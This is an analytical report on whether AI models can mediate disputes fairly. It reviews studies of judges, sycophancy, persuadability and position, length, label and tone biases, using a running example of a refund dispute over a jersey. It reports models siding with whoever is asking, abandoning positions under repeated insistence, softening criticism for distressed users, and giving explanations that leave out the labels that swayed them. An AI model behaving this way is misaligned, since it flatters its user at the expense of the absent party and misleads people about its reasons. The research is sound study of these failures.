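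*Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) discusses racial bias alongside anchoring as an example of intuition influencing judges. In one experiment, Wistrich, Rachlinski and their colleagues gave 133 judges the Implicit Association Test, which compares how fast people sort faces and words when white faces share a key with good words and when black faces do. A person who is faster in the first arrangement is said to have an implicit preference for white people. By this measure, 87% of the white judges had such a preference, while the black judges showed no clear preference overall.

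Before taking the test, the judges decided some invented criminal cases. Before two of these cases, the researchers flashed words on a screen too briefly for most people to read. Half of the judges saw words associated with black Americans, and the rest saw unrelated words. The race-related words made no overall difference to the sentences. Judges with a white preference were somewhat harsher after seeing them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

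In another case, the file stated the defendant's race. White judges convicted the black defendant 73% of the time and the white defendant 80% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Black judges convicted the black defendant 50% of the time and the white defendant 92% of the time, though this group included only 44 black and Latino judges. In an earlier experiment with the same case, white participants who weren't judges convicted the black defendant 90% of the time and the white defendant 70% of the time.

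One explanation is that the white judges noticed the defendant's race and took care not to let it affect them. If so, the Albuquerque judges, who knew researchers were studying ethnicity, may have done the same. Mediators who don't know anyone is checking have less reason to be careful.

We can't use the experiments to estimate how biased mediators are, because mediators don't issue verdicts and have more ways to influence the result. But the experiments make it hard to assume that training and professional experience remove bias. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of experiments and field studies, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) also report that several factors outside the law influence judges.

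### Why the human baseline is thin

The review *Family mediation* (2010) notes that relatively few robust studies have yet examined what happens in mediation sessions. Confidentiality is one obstacle. Researchers can interview the participants instead, but Greatbatch and Dingwall warn that people describe their own conduct in ways that make them look competent. *Minorities, Mediation, and Method* (2008) draws on law students' reports from more than 125 cases involving minority parties or mediators. Such reports can describe how culture affects a conversation, but they can't show what the same parties would have agreed to with a different mediator.

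Nobody can rerun a human mediation with the parties swapped, so researchers compare different cases and adjust for the differences they know about, which requires large samples. Settlements in Albuquerque varied so much that LaFree and Rack would have needed roughly 200 Anglo and 200 minority claimants to detect a 10-point ethnic gap four times out of five, even if their cases were otherwise comparable. Their mediation sample had 105 Anglo and 48 minority claimants.

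Partiality is also hard to measure when parties can choose their mediator. If landlords usually do well with a particular mediator, she may favour them, or they may choose her when they have strong cases. Parties also choose whether to mediate, and in Albuquerque claimants with lawyers were more likely to refuse. LaFree and Rack also had to leave out the 94 mediated cases in which the parties reached no agreement. A study of settlements would exclude any case in which the mediator's partiality drove one side to walk out.

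Studying a language model avoids several of these problems. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 1,782 recorded versions of the jersey dispute. To study human mediators in live conversations, they had to recruit 294 people for 98 disputes. They studied effectiveness rather than partiality, but a researcher could test for partiality by swapping the parties' names in the same recordings and running the model again. The results also wouldn't depend on which parties had chosen the mediator. But recorded disputants can't react to the model's messages, so replaying a conversation reveals more about a mediator's choices than about the final settlement.

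### The same error in every case

Even if human and AI mediators made errors of the same average size, the AI errors could favor one side more in total. Suppose 1,000 pairs of people bring the jersey dispute to mediation, and bias moves each refund by $5. If the pairs use different human mediators, who lean toward the buyer or the seller independently and with equal probability, most of the errors cancel, and one side typically gains about $160 overall. If every pair uses the same AI model and it always leans toward the seller, sellers gain $5,000.

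The difference depends on how closely the errors are correlated. If errors average zero across possible mediators, each has variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, then the average error over n disputes has variance

σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average error gets closer to zero as the number of disputes grows if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but not if they are identical (ρ = 1). Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the typical net gain in the example from about $160 to about $1,600.

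Human mediators' errors aren't independent either, because mediators share training and prejudices. In Albuquerque, minority claimants obtained less on average with every combination of mediators. If human mediators are on average as biased against a group as an AI model is, the group loses the same total amount under both. But the losses would probably vary more under human mediators, and some members of the group would get a mediator who was biased in their favor.

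When one model is widely used, a party may not be able to find an alternative with different tendencies. A company with thousands of disputes can also learn what the model tends to favour and adapt its arguments. But a repeated error is easier to find than one that varies between mediators, and if the developer corrects it, the correction applies to every later dispute that uses the updated model.

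## Siding with the party who asks or pushes hardest

A language model might consistently favour whoever is typing, rather than buyers or sellers as a group. If buyers and sellers opened cases equally often, this bias would roughly cancel out over many disputes, though each one would still be unfair. On a platform where the buyer always opens the case, buyers would gain every time.

People often confuse three tendencies here. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour the views or interests of the person it is answering. In the jersey dispute, a sycophantic model leans toward whichever party asks it who is right, even though the facts are the same. Yielding to pressure means giving up a position because someone keeps insisting, without any new reason. For example, the model drops the partial refund it had suggested when the seller repeats for the fifth time that all sales are final. A model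 might also give more weight to whoever says more. If the buyer sends thirty messages and the seller six, the model's proposal may follow the buyer's account even though the buyer never insisted on anything.

Each tendency needs its own test. To test for sycophancy, a researcher keeps the text fixed and changes who is asking. To test the effect of pressure, the researcher repeats a party's position without adding reasons. To test the effect of volume, the researcher makes a party's text longer without adding facts.

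### How training rewards agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy is that models pick it up from the human ratings used in training. A second model, which predicts those ratings, gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If people choose answers that agree with them even slightly more often than answers that disagree, agreement gets a higher score, and training for high scores can make the language model more likely to agree in every conversation.

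Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly people prefer agreeable answers in three datasets of human choices, using a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, the same as in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries, they did so only about 52% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that raters simply like flattery, because the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

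Their figures are less reassuring for contested claims about morals or relationships, where the preferred answer was more agreeable by 19.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 14.7 in HH-RLHF, compared with 8.6 and 10.6 overall. When such a claim was plainly wrong, the margin in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by choosing different raters or giving them different instructions.

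Developers also use language models as raters when training other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave a rater values likely to make it favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A small model trained with this rater agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with a rater instructed to play those values down. The effect is modest, and values picked at random pushed in both directions. But someone building a mediator would probably choose empathy and social harmony for its rater.

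### Sixty disputes with both sides told

Most tests of sycophancy give the model one person's story, but in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave it both sides. They wrote 60 disputes in 15 categories, including overhanging trees, loans, inheritance and child custody. For each dispute, they fixed the facts and wrote a first-person paragraph from each party's point of view. The prompt labelled one paragraph "my side" and the other "their side", then asked the model to choose "You" or "Them". They ran each dispute four ways, with either party as the user and either paragraph first, for 240 prompts in total. Only the labels and the order changed, so a model that judged only the content would back the same party whoever was asking.

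Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits, or log odds. If the model sides with one party with probability p and with the other with probability 1 − p, the logit is ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit of 0 means an even split, 2 means an 88% chance of siding with the first party, and −2 means a 12% chance. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Making a party the user instead of the opponent raised support for that party by an average of 9.34 logits in GPT-4.1 and 16.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. If GPT-4.1 were otherwise evenly split on the jersey dispute, and the shift were divided equally between the two directions, it would pick the buyer about 99% of the time when the buyer asked and about 1% when the seller asked. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, but GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

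The logits show that giving a model both accounts isn't enough to make it impartial. We can't use them to estimate how many dollars a proposed refund would move, because a forced one-word verdict isn't mediation and a model free to write a paragraph might hedge.

### Instructions and blinding

In Christian and Mazor's tests, instructions did not reliably make models neutral. When told not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party instead, with an average shift of −5.94 logits. In an evenly balanced dispute, that would mean backing the user only about 5% of the time. Other wordings, such as asking the model to ignore which party was the user, reduced GPT-4.1's sycophancy but didn't remove it. Qwen's shift towards the user stayed above 11 logits whatever the instruction.

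Blinding, which means withholding facts that should not affect a decision, reduced sycophancy to well below the level that any instruction achieved on its own. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and put the question to a fresh copy of the model. They then showed the copy's answer to the original model, as if the original had made the query itself. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded answer in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%.

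Some sycophancy remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen also accepted favourable answers more often, but its published rates for the two cases are both higher than its overall rate, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, because the models overrode an unbiased answer that was available to them. The results would also fit a model that simply combines the blinded answer with its own leaning toward the user, and so rejects the blinded answer more often when the two conflict.

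When the models could choose whether to query a copy, they rarely did in these disputes, and they often left out information the copy needed. Whoever deploys an AI mediator could avoid both problems by having ordinary software replace the labels and by using the blinded answer directly.

The same study tested how race and gender affect 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Both models' answers shifted systematically with these details. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without knowing them increased the average distance between its answers and the ones it gave when it didn't know them, from 3.85 logits to 9.24. When the models could see the answer of a copy that hadn't been given the details, neither showed a significant bias for or against any group. These results are a reason to doubt how much Adri's instruction to disregard demographic information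 helps. Deleting the information before the model sees it would be safer.

### Newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B is older, so current models may behave differently. Later studies use other tests, but they suggest the problem persists.

One of these tests comes from ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and others. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. ELEPHANT pairs each post whose writer the forum judged blameless with a version told from the other person's side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A model fails if it tells both of them that they did nothing wrong.

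In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 such pairs on newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using both the public apps and the programming interfaces through which companies build products. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sided with both tellers in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. On ELEPHANT's four measures combined, which also cover softened criticism and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic in their apps. The apps may carry extra instructions to be warm, but Klem and Peters couldn't test this. A mediator who pastes a case into an app may therefore get a more flattering answer than a company using the same model through the programming interface, and testing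 one doesn't show how the other will behave.

ELEPHANT's test is looser than Christian and Mazor's. Its two versions of a conflict leave out different details and word the rest differently, so the model isn't judging the same text twice. Klem and Peters treat siding with both people as inconsistent, but some conflicts are nobody's fault, since a teenager can reasonably be annoyed with his or her mother for going out even if it was reasonable for her to go.

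### Persistence and distress

Christian and Mazor's users asked only once, but in *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues had a language model play users who argued with an assistant for ten turns, five from each side. In their running example, a team lead insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the team lead only says "I need you to take my side", but it should change its view if the team lead produces a message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate.

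Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, the models gave way to insistence alone in 33% of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. They never failed to update when a user supplied good evidence, so the weakness was in telling pressure from reasons. Overall sycophancy ranged from 26.2% of these conversations for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because 94% of the failures came after the assistant's first reply, a test that stops after one answer would miss most of them. These rates don't estimate ordinary behaviour, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (one of the eight models) failed on only one, kept that version.

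Instructions worked better here than they had for Christian and Mazor. A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. It also made the models colder. In conversations designed to test emotional support, Gemini's rate of ignoring or misdescribing the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth prevented most of this loss of warmth in the four models tested with it, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt using their own scoring rules. Because each conversation contains only one person's account, the study can't show whether an accuracy instruction makes a model favor the absent party.

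A user's distress can sway a model even when the user doesn't insist. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to comment on a Reddit poster's conduct as an outside observer would, then sent them the same post as if the user had written it. When a model had criticised the conduct as an observer, it withheld that criticism from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Shifts in the opposite direction were rare. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because only the observer version asked for an evaluation.

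The comparison of emotional states doesn't have this flaw. Most models became even more sycophantic when told that the user had recently been in a particular mood, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy rose by a further 17 to 25 points. The models often avoided judgment rather than openly agreeing. In the jersey dispute, the buyer is likely to mention a dying nephew, while the seller only has a business to talk about. If the same thing happens in mediation, the mediator will point out the weaknesses in the seller's case but not in the buyer's.

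### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

A mediator needs people to consider that they might be partly wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tells people they are not wrong. They first collected 2,000 posts whose writers a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven models judged the writer not to be at fault in 51% of these cases on average.

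They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a flattering or a critical answer. In the second, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts.

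The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain part of the result. Participants still rated its answers as 9% better and trusted it more, which gives a developer that trains on user ratings a reason to keep the model sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than actual apologies. They also compared two kinds of AI advice, so some of the gap could come from the critical model making people more conciliatory.

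### From one user to two

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations between one person and a model. How much of it applies to mediation depends on how the parties communicate with the mediator.

In a joint chat, both parties write in the same conversation, which most models have no way to represent directly. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat interfaces provide a single "user" role, so a deployer has to merge everyone's messages into it and mark who wrote what. Since neither party is "me", the bias that Christian and Mazor measured may shrink. But the model still replies to the latest message, and it may treat whoever wrote that message as the person to please. If so, a party would benefit from sending more messages. A buyer who wrote 30 of 36 messages would be the latest speaker 83% of the time.

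In separate private talks, each party is temporarily the only user, as in the one-person studies. Sycophancy can then do harm even if the mediator flatters both parties equally and so satisfies swap invariance. Suppose the buyer could sue for $75, each side would spend $10 worth of time on the case, and the buyer's real chance of winning is 50%. The buyer should then accept anything above $27.50, and the seller should pay anything up to $47.50. If the private talks raise each party's estimate of its own chances by 15 points, the buyer will want at least $38.75 and the seller will pay no more than $36.25, so no amount is acceptable to both.

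Mild sycophancy may not go that far. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was 28.7 points more likely to mention a consideration when it supported the participant's initial leaning. Conversations with it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, much more than conversations with a version whose gap was 58.7 points. People can apparently allow for some one-sidedness if they also hear some points against their view.

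Private talks can also tilt the proposal that follows. If the model writes its proposal at the end of the buyer's chat, the buyer is still the user. The deployer could instead start a fresh session with both summaries under neutral labels, which applies Christian and Mazor's blinding to mediation. This would hide who is asking, but it would not remove any flattery already in the summaries.

The risk is greatest when one party brings the system. Suppose the buyer pastes both accounts into a personal ChatGPT account, asks for a fair settlement and sends the answer to the seller. This is almost exactly Christian and Mazor's set-up, except that the assistant may also remember things about the buyer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory profile drawn from two weeks of a person's real conversations, then asked for personal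 advice. Agreement with the user rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but didn't change significantly in GPT-5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect across 14 models. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

Such cases may become common, because assistants built around one person are now used in family chats and group planning, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. Some are openly meant to serve one person. The prompt for a group-chat assistant in *MuPPET* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep secrets, includes the line "You primarily act in support of this user." An assistant with that instruction may be a good adviser to the buyer, but the seller shouldn't accept it as a mediator.

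### Does the more assertive party win?

Some researchers expect an AI mediator to favour the party who pushes hardest. Yang and colleagues suggest that models without a rule for settling conflicts between users may favour "assertive wording, frequent roles, or superficially dominant narratives". Their experiments don't test this, because they check whether models follow explicit rules, such as putting a chief executive's instructions above an engineer's, and disputants have no such ranking. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) warns that a model judging a debate between AI agents can echo confident phrasing even when the content is wrong, but this is part of the paper's definition of sycophancy, not a measured result.

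Designers already guard against this risk. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a model acting as facilitator to consider stepping in when one or two people dominate, or when someone hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines. This might help a quiet seller speak, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving more weight to what the buyer had already said.

No published experiment seems to have tested a model mediating between two live people who differ in assertiveness or in how much they write. Hale and Gratch came close, with human sellers and a live AI mediator, but a language model played every buyer and the two sides had to take turns, so they sent almost the same number of messages. The claim that the more assertive party wins is therefore an inference from one-user studies, and it could be wrong, because in mediation the other party can object.

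An experiment could settle it. Pairs of people would act out the jersey dispute. One person in each pair would be coached either to restate demands firmly or to write three times as much, in both cases without adding facts or offers. The coached person would be the buyer in half the disputes and the seller in the other half. Some pairs would have an AI mediator and others would not. The unmediated pairs are needed because forceful people may get better deals even without a mediator, by wearing down their opponents. The mediator's effect is the coached party's advantage with the mediator minus the advantage without it.

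This would take far more people than the 164 sellers Hale and Gratch recruited. If refunds varied with a standard deviation of $25, an 80% chance of detecting a $5 contribution would require about 780 disputes in each of four groups (coached and uncoached, with and without the mediator), or more than 3,000 in total for each style of coaching. A simpler first step would be to rewrite one party's messages in recorded disputes to be more insistent or longer, and compare the mediator's next proposal with the one it makes from the original messages. That would show whether the model itself shifts its proposals in that party's favor.

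## How order, length and advocacy quality change a model's verdict

Even if a deployer hides which party is asking, the model still compares two submissions. One has to come first, one is usually longer, and one may be better argued. Most of the evidence on how much these differences matter comes from models that had to pick a winner, so it applies most directly to arbitration and to mediators who evaluate claims.

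To compare two submissions, a program joins them into one text and adds a question about who should win. The order, labels and wording can therefore all affect the answer. Four biases can result:

- **Position bias:** a consistent preference for whatever comes first, or last.
- **Length bias:** a preference for the longer submission when the extra words add nothing relevant.
- **Source-label bias:** a preference based on who supposedly wrote a submission, or when.
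- **Framing bias:** a preference for one way of wording the same facts, such as with more emotion, confidence or precise-sounding detail.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish biases from errors. A model makes an error if it rejects the seller's defence in the jersey dispute because it doesn't know consumer law. If it would have accepted the same defence in a different position or at greater length, the model is biased.

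### Lean and instability

Researchers usually test for position bias by running each case in both orders and counting how often the winner changes. This flip rate doesn't reveal whether the model prefers one position. Suppose two systems each judge 100 disputes in both orders:

| Result over the two runs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The same party wins both times | 70 | 70 |
| Whoever comes first wins both times | 28 | 15 |
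| Whoever comes second wins both times | 2 | 15 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wins for the first submission | 63% | 50% |

If whichever submission comes first wins both times in a share *a* of disputes, and whichever comes second wins both times in a share *b*, the flip rate is a + b. The first submission's share of all wins is 1/2 + (a − b)/2. System A favours the first submission, so a platform that always puts the complaint before the reply would give every complainant an advantage. System B favours neither position, but its verdicts in close cases depend partly on luck.

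A model can change its verdict when the same question is repeated, so some flips have nothing to do with order. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. Yagubyan also varied the order between runs, so position may explain part of this. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the effect of order from that of repetition by sending each original prompt twice. They take the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places and subtract the share that change when the prompt is repeated.

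The way researchers read the verdict can also distort the result. One shortcut is to compare the probabilities of, say, "X" and "Y" as the first token, even if the model was about to write "Let's compare". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 cases in which small Qwen3 models would not have begun with a verdict in both orders. With the shortcut, swapping the order of the answers flipped the verdict in 89.7% of these cases, compared with 47.5% when the models wrote out an answer. In 827 of its 829 flips, the shortcut picked whichever answer came first. Accuracy barely changed in most tests, so the shortcut mainly misleads people who are checking a model for bias. The two other model families in the study nearly always began with a verdict, so the finding rests on Qwen3.

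### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

Order and advocacy should matter most in close cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) therefore uses 15 appeals on which the real judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always written by two different advocates, and then named a winner.

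The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should let each advocate win about half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

Persuadability is how far the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds 50%, so it is 0 if two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across judges, which means the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

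Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order in the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which were usually the strongest and weakest advocates. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. In another test, the judge first decided the case without any arguments, then saw it again with only an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. The table shows six of the judges.

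| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most lopsided pairing | Winner changed when order reversed | First party's share of wins | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 51% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 51% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 44% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 16% | 53% | 76% |
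| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 51% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano changed the winner most often but didn't lean toward either party. Mistral Small changed it less often but sided with the second party 65% of the time. According to the published figures, two of the 20 judges leaned significantly toward the first party and five toward the second. Suttle and Lillis also count Gemini as leaning toward the first, but its 51% could easily be due to chance.

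Some flips may be ordinary instability. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, and its 11% flip rate is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so identical runs would disagree in only 3% to 6% of cases, and instability is unlikely to explain its 18% flip rate.

The persuadability score is hard to interpret without the one-advocate test. Gemini rarely changed its verdict in either test, which suggests that it judged the cases independently. GPT-5-nano looked just as independent when given both sides, but a single argument changed its verdict 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis conclude that such models have trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. A model that accepts any argument will choose more or less at random between two opposing ones.

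In another version of the one-advocate test, the judge's initial verdict stayed in the conversation and the opposing argument followed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its verdict in 55% of trials, up from 11%, and Suttle and Lillis link this increase to sycophancy. GPT-5.1's reversal rate fell from 17% to 11%. The set-up resembles a private talk in which a mediator offers a tentative view and the party objects, though the experiment didn't involve mediation.

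Position bias may be weaker in newer models and easier comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues report that five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. But one answer in each pair was known to be better. In the jersey dispute, nothing establishes what the website said, so the order could more easily change the verdict.

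### Persuasion by content and by skill

A decision-maker with zero persuadability would be a bad one. Suttle and Lillis point out that the right to a hearing means little if nothing a party says can change the result. An advocate may also notice something the decision-maker missed. If the seller's representative shows that the buyer's screenshot dates from after the sale, a mediator should take that into account. But if both representatives make equally good points, the mediator shouldn't change the refund because one phrased them better. A system that responds to phrasing favors whoever has the better advocate, and parties don't have equal access to good advocacy.

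Suttle and Lillis tested whether the content of an advocate's arguments helps persuade the judges. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made, which should help weak advocates catch up if content matters. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 judges, but never significantly. They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself that had the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups (two advocates before four judges), with win rates from 51% to 68%. Suttle and Lillis treat this as good evidence that content plays a part, but it is weaker than eight independent results would be, because the same two advocates argued the same cases before every judge.

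They also expected that, if content matters, models would be easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones, because models know more American law and can better recognise a good point. This was true in 34 of 40 comparisons. But with only five cases per country, the particular cases could explain the difference.

For comparison with the model judges, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, as the model judges consistently did. The model judges' ratings may therefore partly reflect a style that appeals to models but makes little difference to lawyers.

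### Length, labels and tone

Zhou and colleagues report that earlier research often found that model judges favor longer answers. Suttle and Lillis couldn't test length directly because submissions were limited to 300 words, but they counted the separate arguments in each one. The side with more arguments won 59% of the time when one version of Qwen3-8B was the judge and 43% when one version of Gemini 3 Pro was. Only eight of the 20 judges showed a significant effect, and three of those favored the side with fewer arguments, so a party can't assume that making more arguments will help. The effect of argument count is also hard to separate from the effect of who wrote the submission, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more arguments than the other advocates.

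Labels can change a verdict even when the text stays the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and had them choose one from each pair. GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human expert and the second as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini's figures for the date labels were 58% and 42%.

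With 100 pairs, some of the smaller differences in the study could be chance. A date can also be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But the models gave a reason for every choice, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness without mentioning a label. A party who reads a mediator's explanation therefore can't rule out that a heading such as "Statement by the legal department" influenced the verdict.

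Tone had an even larger effect on typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They are far cheaper than ordinary language models, so a deployer might use them to screen disputes. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight and found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight also changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and several chose an answer described as the one most people preferred. Most of the tests mainly changed verdicts in which the model already had low confidence. Such a system could side against an angry buyer with a good case because of the complaint's tone.

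### Order effects in people

People may be just as sensitive to order. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without deliberate manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 people read those.

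People sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time, a rate calculated from the overall figures. The model judges in the appeals experiment sided with the first party between 35% and 58% of the time, so people look at least as biased as most of the models. But the tasks differ, and the debate study used only four stories. The correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their choices, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories. If the correct side spoke first in the two easier stories, people would appear to favor the first speaker even without any order effect. Running each story in both orders would have shown whether order mattered.

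The researchers also gave one side of most debates a rhetorical advantage, such as extra length, technical jargon or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved people 8.6 percentage points toward that side. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11 points, but the 95% range ran from about −1 to 22. The longer side also had an additional supporting reason, so length may not explain the whole effect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one language model, which probably makes the 8.6-point average larger than it would be for ordinary wordiness or jargon.

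### From verdicts to settlement proposals

None of these experiments measured settlement proposals. When a judge has to name a winner, a tiny preference can reverse the verdict. Yagubyan also had the models score each answer separately out of ten. The two answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models regularly named a winner. If refund proposals behave like these scores, reversing the order might move them by only a few dollars. But a proposal also depends on which issues the mediator considers important, and the first submission could affect that in ways a verdict doesn't show.

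### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Running the mediator with the statements in both orders and averaging the results works best when the results are numbers. If the mediator proposes a $50 refund with the buyer's statement first and $30 with the seller's first, the average is $40. This removes the effect of order if going first helps both parties equally. But two proposals about who should apologise can't be averaged. Averaging also doesn't remove the effects of length, labels, tone and advocacy, because they are the same in both runs.

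A deployer could instead declare a tie whenever the model picks different winners in the two orders. This avoids presenting an unstable verdict as a firm one, but matching verdicts are weak evidence of a stable view, since a model choosing at random would also match half the time. In Yagubyan's experiment, it took an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority across all 50 runs. More runs give a better estimate of what the model tends to decide, but they don't make that tendency fair. The deployer also has to decide what outcome follows a tie, and choosing the midpoint between the parties' claims would reward inflated claims.

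Limiting the length of submissions reduces the advantage of writing more, but it doesn't make the parties equally persuasive. Under the 300-word limit in the appeals experiment, the stronger advocate still won up to 91% of contests. A strict limit can also hurt a party whose case takes longer to explain. Zhou and colleagues mention adjusting scores for length afterwards instead, but that risks penalising a submission that is long because it contains more evidence.

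Using several models helps when their biases differ. The judges in the appeals experiment leaned in different directions, so a panel would cancel out some of their bias. Yagubyan's two models chose the same winner for only 76% of the pairs, so a verdict can also depend heavily on which model is used. But a panel can't correct a bias that its members share. If the same style of advocacy sways every model, as it seemed to sway the 20 judges, adding models only makes the result look more certain.

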